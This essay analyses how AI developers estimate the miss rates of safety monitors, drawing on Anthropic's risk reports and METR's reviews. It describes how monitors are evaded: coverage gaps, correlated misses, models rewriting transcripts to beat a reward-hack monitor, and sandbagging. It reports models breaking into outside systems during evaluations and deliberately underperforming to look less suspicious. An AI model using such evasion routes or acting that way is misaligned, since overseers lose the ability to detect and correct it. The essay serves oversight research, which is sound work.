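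Comparing a monitor's 1% miss rate with aviation's one-in-a-billion target is usually unfair to both fields, because aviation has no better figure for the chance that its software contains a fatal error or that an attacker will get through. It is fairer to ask whether the AI developer's engineering discipline and security assessment are as good as aviation's.

### A probability against a specified adversary

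A measured miss rate can still be meaningful. It is a conditional probability, the chance of a miss given an attempt, so a developer can measure it by staging attempts without knowing how often a real adversary would make them. The developer has to specify how capable the adversary is, what it knows about the safeguards and what it is trying to do.

When an aircraft is designed for a condition such as landing in very low visibility, the FAA usually has the manufacturer set the probability of encountering that condition to one. The manufacturer must then show that the aircraft is safe enough in that condition. An AI developer can likewise assume that the model will attempt harm, and base its safety estimate only on the chance of stopping it.

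A developer could also establish the figures needed by testing. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent staged attempts without a miss would support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 1,000. The claim would not cover a stronger adversary, or one that had learned from being caught. The result also would not show how closely the red team resembles a real misaligned model. The developer would have to repeat the test for each more capable model, because that model would be a new adversary.

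## Estimating how often monitoring misses a misbehaving AI model

A developer can estimate a monitor's miss rate by staging harmful attempts and measuring the fraction that the monitor fails to flag. The result depends on how many false alarms the developer will tolerate and how closely the staged attempts resemble what a misaligned model would do.

### Red-team evaluation as a measurement

Testers first choose a harm, such as a hidden weakness in a program, and a setting, such as a coding agent with its everyday tools and permissions. They also have to define an attempt, because the miss rate can depend on whether they count single actions or whole sessions. Suppose a monitor catches 10% of harmful actions, and each harmful session contains 30 of them. If the catches are independent, the monitor flags at least one harmful action in about 96% of those sessions.

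An adversary, either a person or a model, then tries to cause the harm while the monitor is running. Testers can also replay recorded attempts through a new monitor. This takes far fewer resources, but the recorded attempts can't adapt to the new monitor.

The testers also run the monitor on ordinary work to measure its false alarm rate, and they set its sensitivity to keep the number of alarms tolerable. They then count how many attempts it catches at that setting. If they adjusted the sensitivity after seeing the attempts, they could make the monitor catch nearly all of them, and the catch rate would measure how well they had fitted the monitor to the test.

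Testers who assume that the model is hostile don't have to estimate how likely a real model is to be hostile, but their result is conditional on that assumption. A miss rate of 1% means that if a model like the test adversary attempts the tested harm in the tested setting, the monitor fails to flag it one time in a hundred, which is different from the probability that harm occurs.

### Catch rates and false alarms

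Many monitors give each piece of work a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The catch rate depends heavily on this threshold. The table shows invented figures for one monitor at three thresholds, in a company whose agents complete 100,000 ordinary tasks a day.

| Ordinary tasks flagged | False alarms per day | Harmful attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 80% |
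| 1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 99% |

The company could truthfully advertise any of the three catch rates. But the 99% is useful only if a person or another system investigates 10,000 false alarms a day carefully enough to notice the one alarm that matters. A published catch rate therefore can't be interpreted without the share of ordinary work the monitor flags. Two monitors can be compared only at the same false-alarm rate, because the one with the higher catch rate may just flag more work of every kind.

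### What 300 attempts can show

Suppose testers stage 300 independent attempts. If the monitor misses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. If it misses three, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, which for three misses in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true miss rate were at the upper end, only 2.5% of such tests would produce three misses or fewer, and if it were at the lower end, only 2.5% would produce three or more.

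| Misses | Attempts | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

All three tests give a catch rate of 99%, but only the largest is enough for a developer to be confident that the monitor misses fewer than 2% of attempts.

The interval accounts only for chance in which attempts were sampled. Like the rule of three, it assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same mixture as real ones. Thirty variations on each of ten ideas may therefore provide little more information than ten independent attempts.

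### When one miss makes the next more likely

Monitoring appears to have an advantage over most safeguards because a misaligned model might have to get past it many times, and the developer may need to catch the model only once. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses five attempts in a row is one in ten billion.

Now suppose the developer is not sure how good the monitor is. There is a 90% chance that it misses 1% of the real adversary's attempts, and a 10% chance that this adversary has a method the monitor can't see at all, so that it misses every one. The average miss rate is

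0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or about 11%. This is the right probability for a single attempt. For five attempts, it is tempting to multiply the average by itself:

0.109⁵ ≈ 0.000015

But the adversary either has the method or doesn't, and that is the same for all five attempts. The correct calculation treats the cases separately:

0.9 × 0.01⁵ + 0.1 × 1⁵ ≈ 0.1

So the probability that all five attempts pass unnoticed is one in ten, about 6,500 times the figure from multiplying the average miss rates. It would also be one in ten for fifty attempts. This is a common-cause failure, like the fault that disables both of an aircraft's pitch channels.

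The 10% is a judgement about what the red team failed to think of, and it accounts for nearly all of the risk in this example. More red-team attempts of the same kind would not reduce it. Three misses in 300 attempts show that the red team had no method that always worked, but not whether someone else has one.

### What Anthropic has published

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily as an agent, and the company's main monitoring was asynchronous, so it examined the model's work afterwards. A "catch" in the update's tests therefore means that the monitor noticed a harmful act, which someone might still have had to undo.

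The monitors ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also read the agent's instructions and the rest of its input. Anthropic reported results for two versions of this second monitor, the later of which reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

Some of the attempts came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where a staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. Others came from benchmarks. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench give a model an ordinary task and a secret side task to do at the same time, and MonitorBench is a fixed set of cases for testing monitors.

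| Test | Caught by the first version | Caught by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| METR tester's medium-effort strategies | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Attacks that a model generated | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Attempts by Anthropic's own red team | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena, with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
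| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 successful side tasks | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases run three times each | 90% | 87% |
| *Ordinary internal traffic flagged* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

This monitor's catch rates range from about zero to 100%, so none of them can serve as its overall catch rate. An average would also mean little, because it would depend on how many tests of each kind Anthropic chose to run.

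Several of the samples are small. The later version missed five of the 69 Minimal-LinuxBench attempts, a miss rate of 7% (95% interval roughly 2% to 16%). Catching five out of five is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%. The MonitorBench result comes from 60 runs but only 20 different cases, so the drop from 90% to 87% could easily be due to chance. The numbers in the top row count strategies that the monitor largely stopped.

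The later version looks clearly better on Minimal-LinuxBench, but it also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. Some of its improvement may therefore come from flagging more of everything rather than from better distinguishing misbehaviour from ordinary activity. Anthropic could separate the two effects by testing both versions at the same false-alarm rate.

The monitor that read only the agent's output caught 96% and 97% of attempts in two versions of the SHADE-Arena test, but only 72% of a set of artificial examples about high-stakes work such as coding and alignment research. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

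Automated filters screen the flags from both monitors before a researcher sees any. They discard 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads the agent's input, and pass on about 30 summaries a week. To test the filters, Anthropic inserted its red team's five attempts into a day's ordinary traffic, and the filters passed on four of them. That is a miss rate of 20%, with an interval from 0.5% to 72%. If the first stage caught 93% of attempts and the filters passed on four-fifths of those, about 74% would reach a researcher. The 74% is very uncertain, but it shows why the first stage's catch rate alone overstates the share of attempts that reach a researcher.

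Anthropic listed other gaps. It had not run a similar test on the filters behind the output-only monitor. It often updated the filters without measuring the effect on the catch rate, so the running system could come to differ from the one tested. It also had not tested the whole chain, from first flag to human reader, against attempts an adversary had designed to evade it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers newer models, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It again includes evaluations of the monitors, and its argument relies first on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed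 this part of the report too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their review can therefore check the company's reasoning, but it adds no new measurements, unlike the three weeks of red-teaming.

### Adversaries stronger than the red team

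A test of the monitoring that Anthropic uses during training shows how much the adversary matters. The monitoring looks for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task as intended. One key component detected about 90% of the tested hacks often enough to treat them as a severe issue. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected, to make detection less likely.

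When the model had one attempt at each rewrite, the monitor detected the hacks less often, but none fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Both tests used the same monitor and differed only in the model's opportunities to learn.

Anthropic considers the 50-attempt version unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor, so they get no such feedback. This is fair for an ordinary training run, but the result then depends on Anthropic continuing to keep the monitor out of training.

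The METR exercise raises the same problem for monitoring in everyday use. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that its researcher had defeated the existing monitors "with modest effort", but it thought that current models would find this very hard. The researcher had made notes and brainstormed in private, whereas a model does much of its thinking in text that a monitor can read. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught him or her almost immediately.

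The METR tester found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. None were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and it has fixed some of the new ones. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model did not name the ones that worried the company. Anthropic's best guess is that the model could not exploit those weaknesses reliably and would not exploit them at all in most attacks. It expects gaps in what the monitors examine to act like a fixed reduction in the catch rate, rather than a way for the model to escape notice every time.

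That puts Anthropic on the optimistic side of the five-attempt example. If the model only occasionally stumbles on a weakness, the monitor's misses are roughly independent and repeated attempts will expose the model, but if it knows the weakness, the misses are correlated. Anthropic concedes that its defences rely to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", and would be less effective if someone who knew the weaknesses had planted instructions in the model's training data. It thinks this very unlikely. But METR's best strategy nearly always worked, so the disagreement is only about whether a model would find it.

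A model might also misbehave only when the monitor is most likely to miss it, whereas a red team that attempts every task in a benchmark measures the average miss rate over those tasks. Anthropic looked for this ability in Mythos Preview. When reasoning at length on SHADE-Arena tasks, the model completed about 3.8% of side tasks unnoticed, compared with almost none for earlier models. When told to act only if confident of success, it attempted one task and succeeded unnoticed about 35% of the time. The same instructions lowered its success rate on Minimal-LinuxBench, so Anthropic thinks the 35% may be a coincidence or a sign that SHADE-Arena makes the choice easier. One task is too little evidence to determine whether the model has this ability.

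The comparison between a human tester and a model also goes out of date. METR's judgement in June applied to the models available then, and the August *Risk Report* gives as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve on a test bench, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably tell that the side-task benchmarks are evaluations. If the model held back, or "sandbagged", and let the monitor catch it, the measured catch rate would make the monitor look better than it is, and the developer might then give the model more freedom.

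Anthropic considers it unlikely that the low scores on the side-task tests are faked. Scores have risen by plausible amounts from one model to the next, and to fake this, a model would have had to aim for a score slightly above its predecessor's without writing down any such plan. Anthropic also tested a version of Mythos Preview that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. That version was no better at avoiding detection, so the low scores probably don't come from reluctance to do something harmful.

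Some of the evidence is less reassuring. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at performing an action at a specified low rate, which Anthropic found surprising in a more capable model. In another evaluation, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, though less confident than for earlier models. Retraining a model specifically to do its best at the side tasks is a common way to expose hidden ability, but Anthropic had not done this. Simple versions of that training would teach the model to evade monitors better than it otherwise could, so the tests would overstate its ability.

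A model's ability to recognise a test matters even more in an alignment assessment, where testers look for misbehaviour that nobody has asked for. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6, the model on which the monitors run. METR thought that test recognition might have weakened the assessment's results, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its confidence was based partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

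In its April report, Anthropic addresses this problem mainly by monitoring the model while its own staff use it for real work, where there is no test to recognise. Its researchers also suppressed the patterns inside the model that correspond to suspecting a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions, but the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited. Anthropic has no direct evidence that this technique would expose a model that behaves well only in tests, and did not use the technique in its most realistic test set-ups.

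In a separate exercise, researchers trained a model to misbehave in a way that would be hard for an audit to find. Audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises of this kind, but this one missed the misbehaviour, while the monitoring system detected it. This is a good reason to have a monitor as well as an audit, but the result comes from a single model, which the researchers had not trained to hide from monitors.

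A model can make the opposite mistake and believe that a real environment is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quoted the company's account of one such case, in which Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

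A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Even when testers know the model recognised the test, they don't know whether to correct the result up or down.

### Tests unlike real use

A monitor's catch rate also depends on the work surrounding the harmful act. In a variant of MonitorBench that Anthropic considers less like its own operations, the later monitor caught 32% of attempts instead of 87%. Anthropic is probably right to give that variant less weight, but the gap is far wider than any statistical interval for the larger samples. Choosing the wrong test can therefore matter more than running too few trials.

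None of Anthropic's tests of covert ability involves the acts it fears most, such as undermining safety research. The side-task benchmarks may also underestimate a misaligned model's covert ability. In these benchmarks, the secret goal is written in the model's instructions, so the model has to avoid mentioning text it has been given. A model whose goal came from training might find it easier to keep the goal secret.

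Anthropic has tried to make its tests more like everyday work. It believes one of its side-task benchmarks, Minimal-LinuxBench, represents its internal use better than SHADE-Arena does. Some test sessions in its alignment assessment now use real tools, copies of its own code and records of real sessions. The company has not measured how much more realistic this makes them, and says it largely does not rely on the improvement.

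Real misbehaviour would be the best test material. Anthropic included seven transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour from its own operations, and the later monitor caught five. People had found many of the seven without using the monitors. The full system also surfaced several of the most serious incidents with Mythos Preview and some previously unnoticed dishonesty. It failed to surface two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, even though the first stage had flagged both.

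Known incidents are a biased sample, however, because somebody had to notice them. Unnoticed incidents are presumably harder to catch, so a catch rate measured on known ones is probably too high. The same problem affects Anthropic's search after the security incidents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The search found all four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may be closer to one independent case than to four.

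Counting the misbehaviour a monitor catches in service can't replace testing the monitor either. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one class of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one piece of model output). If the monitoring caught only half of these cases, the true share could be as high as 0.02%. Anthropic also reported that its monitoring had found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. A count of zero can't be corrected in the same way, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero. How reassuring it is depends on whether the monitor would have recognised such behaviour, and the main evidence for that comes from staged attempts.

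## Turning a miss rate into a probability of catastrophe

To turn a monitor's miss rate into a probability of catastrophe, a developer also needs to know three things that a red-team evaluation doesn't measure: how much activity the monitor never examines, how often models attempt harm, and how often an attempt that gets through ends in catastrophe.

### Activity the monitor never examines

Coverage is the share of a model's activity that a safeguard actually examines. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the harmful attempts it examines, but never sees 5% of activity. Every attempt in that 5% gets through, along with 1% of the attempts in the other 95%:

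0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The overall miss rate is about 6%, six times the rate measured in the test. Most of the misses come from the gap, so even a perfect monitor would only lower the rate to 5%.

This calculation assumes that harmful attempts are spread evenly across all activity. If a misaligned model could tell which activity nobody examined and made half its attempts there, the overall miss rate would be about 50%.

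A developer that can't examine all of a model's activity does better to examine a random sample. Suppose the monitor reads a random quarter of all activity and catches 99% of the harmful acts it reads. A single harmful act has about a 25% chance of being caught, but a model that commits ten has a 94% chance of being caught at least once. If the monitor instead always skipped the same part of the activity, the model could commit any number of harmful acts there without being caught.

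Anthropic's monitoring has both random samples and fixed gaps, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary on the company's August 2026 document. One monitor checked all the output it covered from the most common agent tools. Another checked a 25% sample of exchanges in which a coding agent might do something with real consequences. Anthropic sampled a fraction of 1% of some other traffic and left out some non-coding uses. It acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. That seems right, since it would remove the fixed gaps without requiring the monitor to check everything.

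The filters that screen Anthropic's flags cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the genuine flags. If the filters in the example above let through only half of the genuine flags, the share of attempts reaching a person would be 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 47%.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

A developer may also overestimate its coverage. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The automated filters block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. They were meant to stop human misuse rather than a misaligned model, but a coverage gap has the same effect in either case.

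Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached any reviewer.

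The miss rate for that traffic was 100%, however well the filters did in tests. The gap had the same effect as a latent failure in an aircraft, where the danger depends on how long a failed backup can go unnoticed. At about 400,000 exchanges a day, a weekly check that the filters blocked a test request on every route would have limited the gap to under three million exchanges. Because the filters had never worked on this route, a single check on the first day would have revealed the problem. The setting was also a common cause of two failures, because it disabled both the safeguard and the records that might have exposed the gap.

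Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts are compatible with misuse in up to about one in ten of the 378. That upper bound matters because Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The company still thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

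Anthropic's February risk report did not account for these platforms. The company has since corrected its February rating for this kind of weapons risk from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other, similar gaps are more likely to exist. A developer that estimates its safeguard's coverage from a diagram of its own systems will leave out the gaps it doesn't know about. It would do better to send test attempts through every route and count how many reach the safeguard.

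### From misses to catastrophes per hour

Once the overall miss rate includes the gaps, a developer can convert it into a rate of catastrophes:

catastrophes per agent-hour = attempts per agent-hour × overall miss rate × share of missed attempts that end in catastrophe

Suppose that agents make one harmful attempt per million hours, that 6% of attempts get through, and that one in a thousand of those ends in catastrophe. These values are invented. The result is

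10⁻⁶ × 0.06 × 10⁻³ = 6 × 10⁻¹¹

or six in 100 billion per hour. That is about 17 times lower than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and a developer might be tempted to advertise it. But if its agents work a billion hours a year, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.06 a year, or one every 17 years.

The share of missed attempts that end in catastrophe is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because it depends on every other safeguard and on events that have never happened. If that share were one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the same calculation would give six catastrophes a year.

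It may not be clear when a missed attempt has led to catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic addressed acts that make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by increasing its probability by half. A model that secretly altered safety research results might harm nobody for years.

### The same hourly rate with different exposure and severity

Multiplying a rate per hour by the hours worked and the harm per event gives the expected harm. The table compares the AI example with an airliner fleet that flies ten million hours a year and exactly meets aviation's limits. It assumes losing an airliner kills 200 people.

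| Case | Events per hour | Hours per year | Expected events per year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One airliner failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |
| A hundred airliner failure conditions | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| AI agents, smaller catastrophe | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 billion | 0.06 | 1,000 | 60 |
| AI agents, larger catastrophe | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 billion | 0.06 | 1 million | 60,000 |

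The AI rate covers every kind of AI catastrophe, so it should be compared with the combined limit for the hundred airliner conditions. The agents then do better than an airliner that just meets its limits if a catastrophe kills a thousand people, and 300 times worse if it kills a million. Real airliners do much better than their limits. A rate of 0.06 a year is about 600,000 times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ per year.

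### Occasional lapses or a rare misaligned model

An average of one attempt per million hours could describe a model that very occasionally attempts something harmful, or it could reflect uncertainty about whether the model is misaligned. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is misaligned and attempts harm once every 1,000 hours, and that otherwise it never does. The average is still one attempt per million hours, and the expected number of catastrophes is still 0.06 a year.

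The risks are quite different, though. With occasional lapses, there is about a 6% chance of at least one catastrophe in any year. With the rare misaligned model, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance of a year with a million attempts, 60,000 misses and 60 catastrophes.

A developer would presumably notice a million attempts. A billion hours a year is about 114,000 agents working around the clock, so the first attempt would probably come within a couple of minutes, and the monitor would probably flag it. If the developer took a day to stop the model, it would make about 2,700 attempts, and the monitor would miss about 160 of them. The expected number of catastrophes would then be about 0.16 instead of 60.

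Response time can therefore matter as much as the miss rate. This holds only if the misses are roughly independent. If the model acted only within a gap in the coverage, no alarm would sound and the expected number would be higher than 60.

### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic separates the chance that a model is misaligned from the harm that would follow. It defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, not of a model as a whole. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it.

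The risk is then the total expected catastrophic harm from such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic concentrates on eight pathways to catastrophe:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- planting weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
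- escaping from the company and operating independently
- running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

It deals separately with harm through other pathways and with misalignment that a person or an AI has engineered on purpose. It splits what remains into a sum:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

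Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown kinds count only if they are severe, meaning they could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

Each term in the sum is a product:

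risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm that nobody prevents

A monitor's miss rate affects the last factor. Anthropic gives no numbers for any of the factors. It supports its ratings with eight numbered claims, five of which fit into the formula.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
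|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient basis for the analysis, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula, but most of the other claims depend on it.

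For harm that can still be reversed, Anthropic argues in Claim 5 that a model would have to make many attempts, that many of them would fall within the monitored activity, that the monitoring would detect at least one, and that staff could then limit the damage. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the rare misaligned model, and it also depends on misses being independent of each other.

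Mowshowitz doubts that a serious attempt would stand out. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so an early sign of something worse might look familiar. Detecting an attempt afterwards is also less useful if the harm is irreversible. Anthropic separately argues that it would probably catch and contain an escaped model before it caused a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz finds this argument unconvincing.

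### Where the factors depend on one another

A sum of products like this is correct by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, but its factors may not be measurable. The multiplication is valid only if each factor is estimated assuming that what the earlier factors describe has gone wrong. For example, to rate the fraction of harm prevented in the pervasive case, Anthropic has to imagine that a model is misaligned across a broad range of inputs and that none of its testing has revealed this.

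Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because, if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would have been badly wrong about its models, and safeguards based on the same understanding would probably fail too. Anthropic itself claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". The low rating for this kind of risk therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that the misalignment isn't there.

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is also less firm than the formula suggests. A model could misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and that context would cover a great deal of ordinary use. Misalignment can also spread from one part of a deployment to another after testing, so a problem that starts in a narrow context may not stay there. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes the analysis of this possibility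 in Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview as largely good, but criticises the report's overall risk assessment for never referring back to it.

Mowshowitz disputes Claim 7, arguing that showing why eight familiar pathways are unlikely provides little evidence about an unfamiliar one, because Anthropic has prepared for those eight in particular. Anthropic's analysis also concentrates on intentional harm, but Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in recent failures at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to a training pipeline.

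### Words instead of numbers

Verbal ratings don't imply a precision that nobody has, but they are hard to multiply. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low probabilities can be anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

Anthropic's support for Claim 3 shows another difficulty. It offers four reasons to doubt that its models have unknown pervasive misalignment:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
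|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

It concludes from these that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Four independent pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but two of these partly overlap, because a model that could hide its misalignment might have gone unnoticed both among the earlier models and in the alignment assessment. If Anthropic used numbers, it would have to decide how much to discount for this overlap.

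Verbal ratings can also make it harder to spot errors in adding up risks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic rates one part of the total risk as "low" in Claim 8, so the total can't be lower than that. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for the total. "Low" may mean something different in Claim 8, but without definitions nobody outside the company can check.

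In February, Anthropic gave some idea of what its likelihood terms meant by describing when they would apply. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks, and people closely reviewed their work, it would consider the harm "very unlikely". If models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, the harm would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and the monitoring. By August, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. The company had therefore moved some way towards the more dangerous situation, and its rating depended more on the models' goals and the monitoring.

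### Why the rating moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published such ratings since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

| Report | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
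| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

In April Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the label at "very low". In August it changed the label, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the old one.

The company attributed the August change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three of the four break-ins by Claude models during security evaluations had come to light by then, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

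None of this changed a particular factor in the formula. Anthropic raised the overall rating because it had become less certain, and the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the report. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty alone justified at least "low", and would lean towards "medium".

The increase was justified, but "uncertainty" understates the reason for it. Anthropic had not noticed the three incidents when they happened. That is evidence about its ability to detect misbehaviour, which Claims 3, 4 and 5 all assume is good.

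### METR's review

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions. METR agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

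METR had reached a similar verdict on the Opus 4.6 report in March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

Reviewers who accept a conclusion but doubt the method behind it must have other grounds for the conclusion. In March those grounds included weeks of public use without a major incident. This is good evidence that the model doesn't often misbehave openly, but much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that a model would try to hide.

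### Inferring absence from silence

Many of Anthropic's claims depend on the inference that it would have seen some sign if its models were covertly misaligned. A Bayesian calculation shows how strongly this inference can support those claims.

Suppose that an observer initially gives a 10% chance that a model is covertly misaligned. Months of monitoring would expose such a model 99% of the time if it couldn't hide, and never if it could. If there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model could hide, the probability that it shows no sign is

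0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

This is the same sum as for the monitor that never saw 5% of activity, because a model that can hide is a gap in coverage. Aligned models also show no sign, so after months of silence the probability that the model is misaligned is

(0.1 × 0.0595) / (0.1 × 0.0595 + 0.9) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%. The result depends mainly on the assumed chance that a misaligned model could hide.

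| Chance that a misaligned model could hide | Probability of misalignment after months of silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

If we knew the model could hide, silence would provide no information, and the probability would stay at 10%. More monitoring of the same kind hardly helps. With a 5% chance of hiding, monitoring that exposed every misaligned model that couldn't hide would reduce the result only from 0.7% to 0.6%. To lower it further, Anthropic needs separate evidence that its models can't hide, which Claim 1 is meant to provide.

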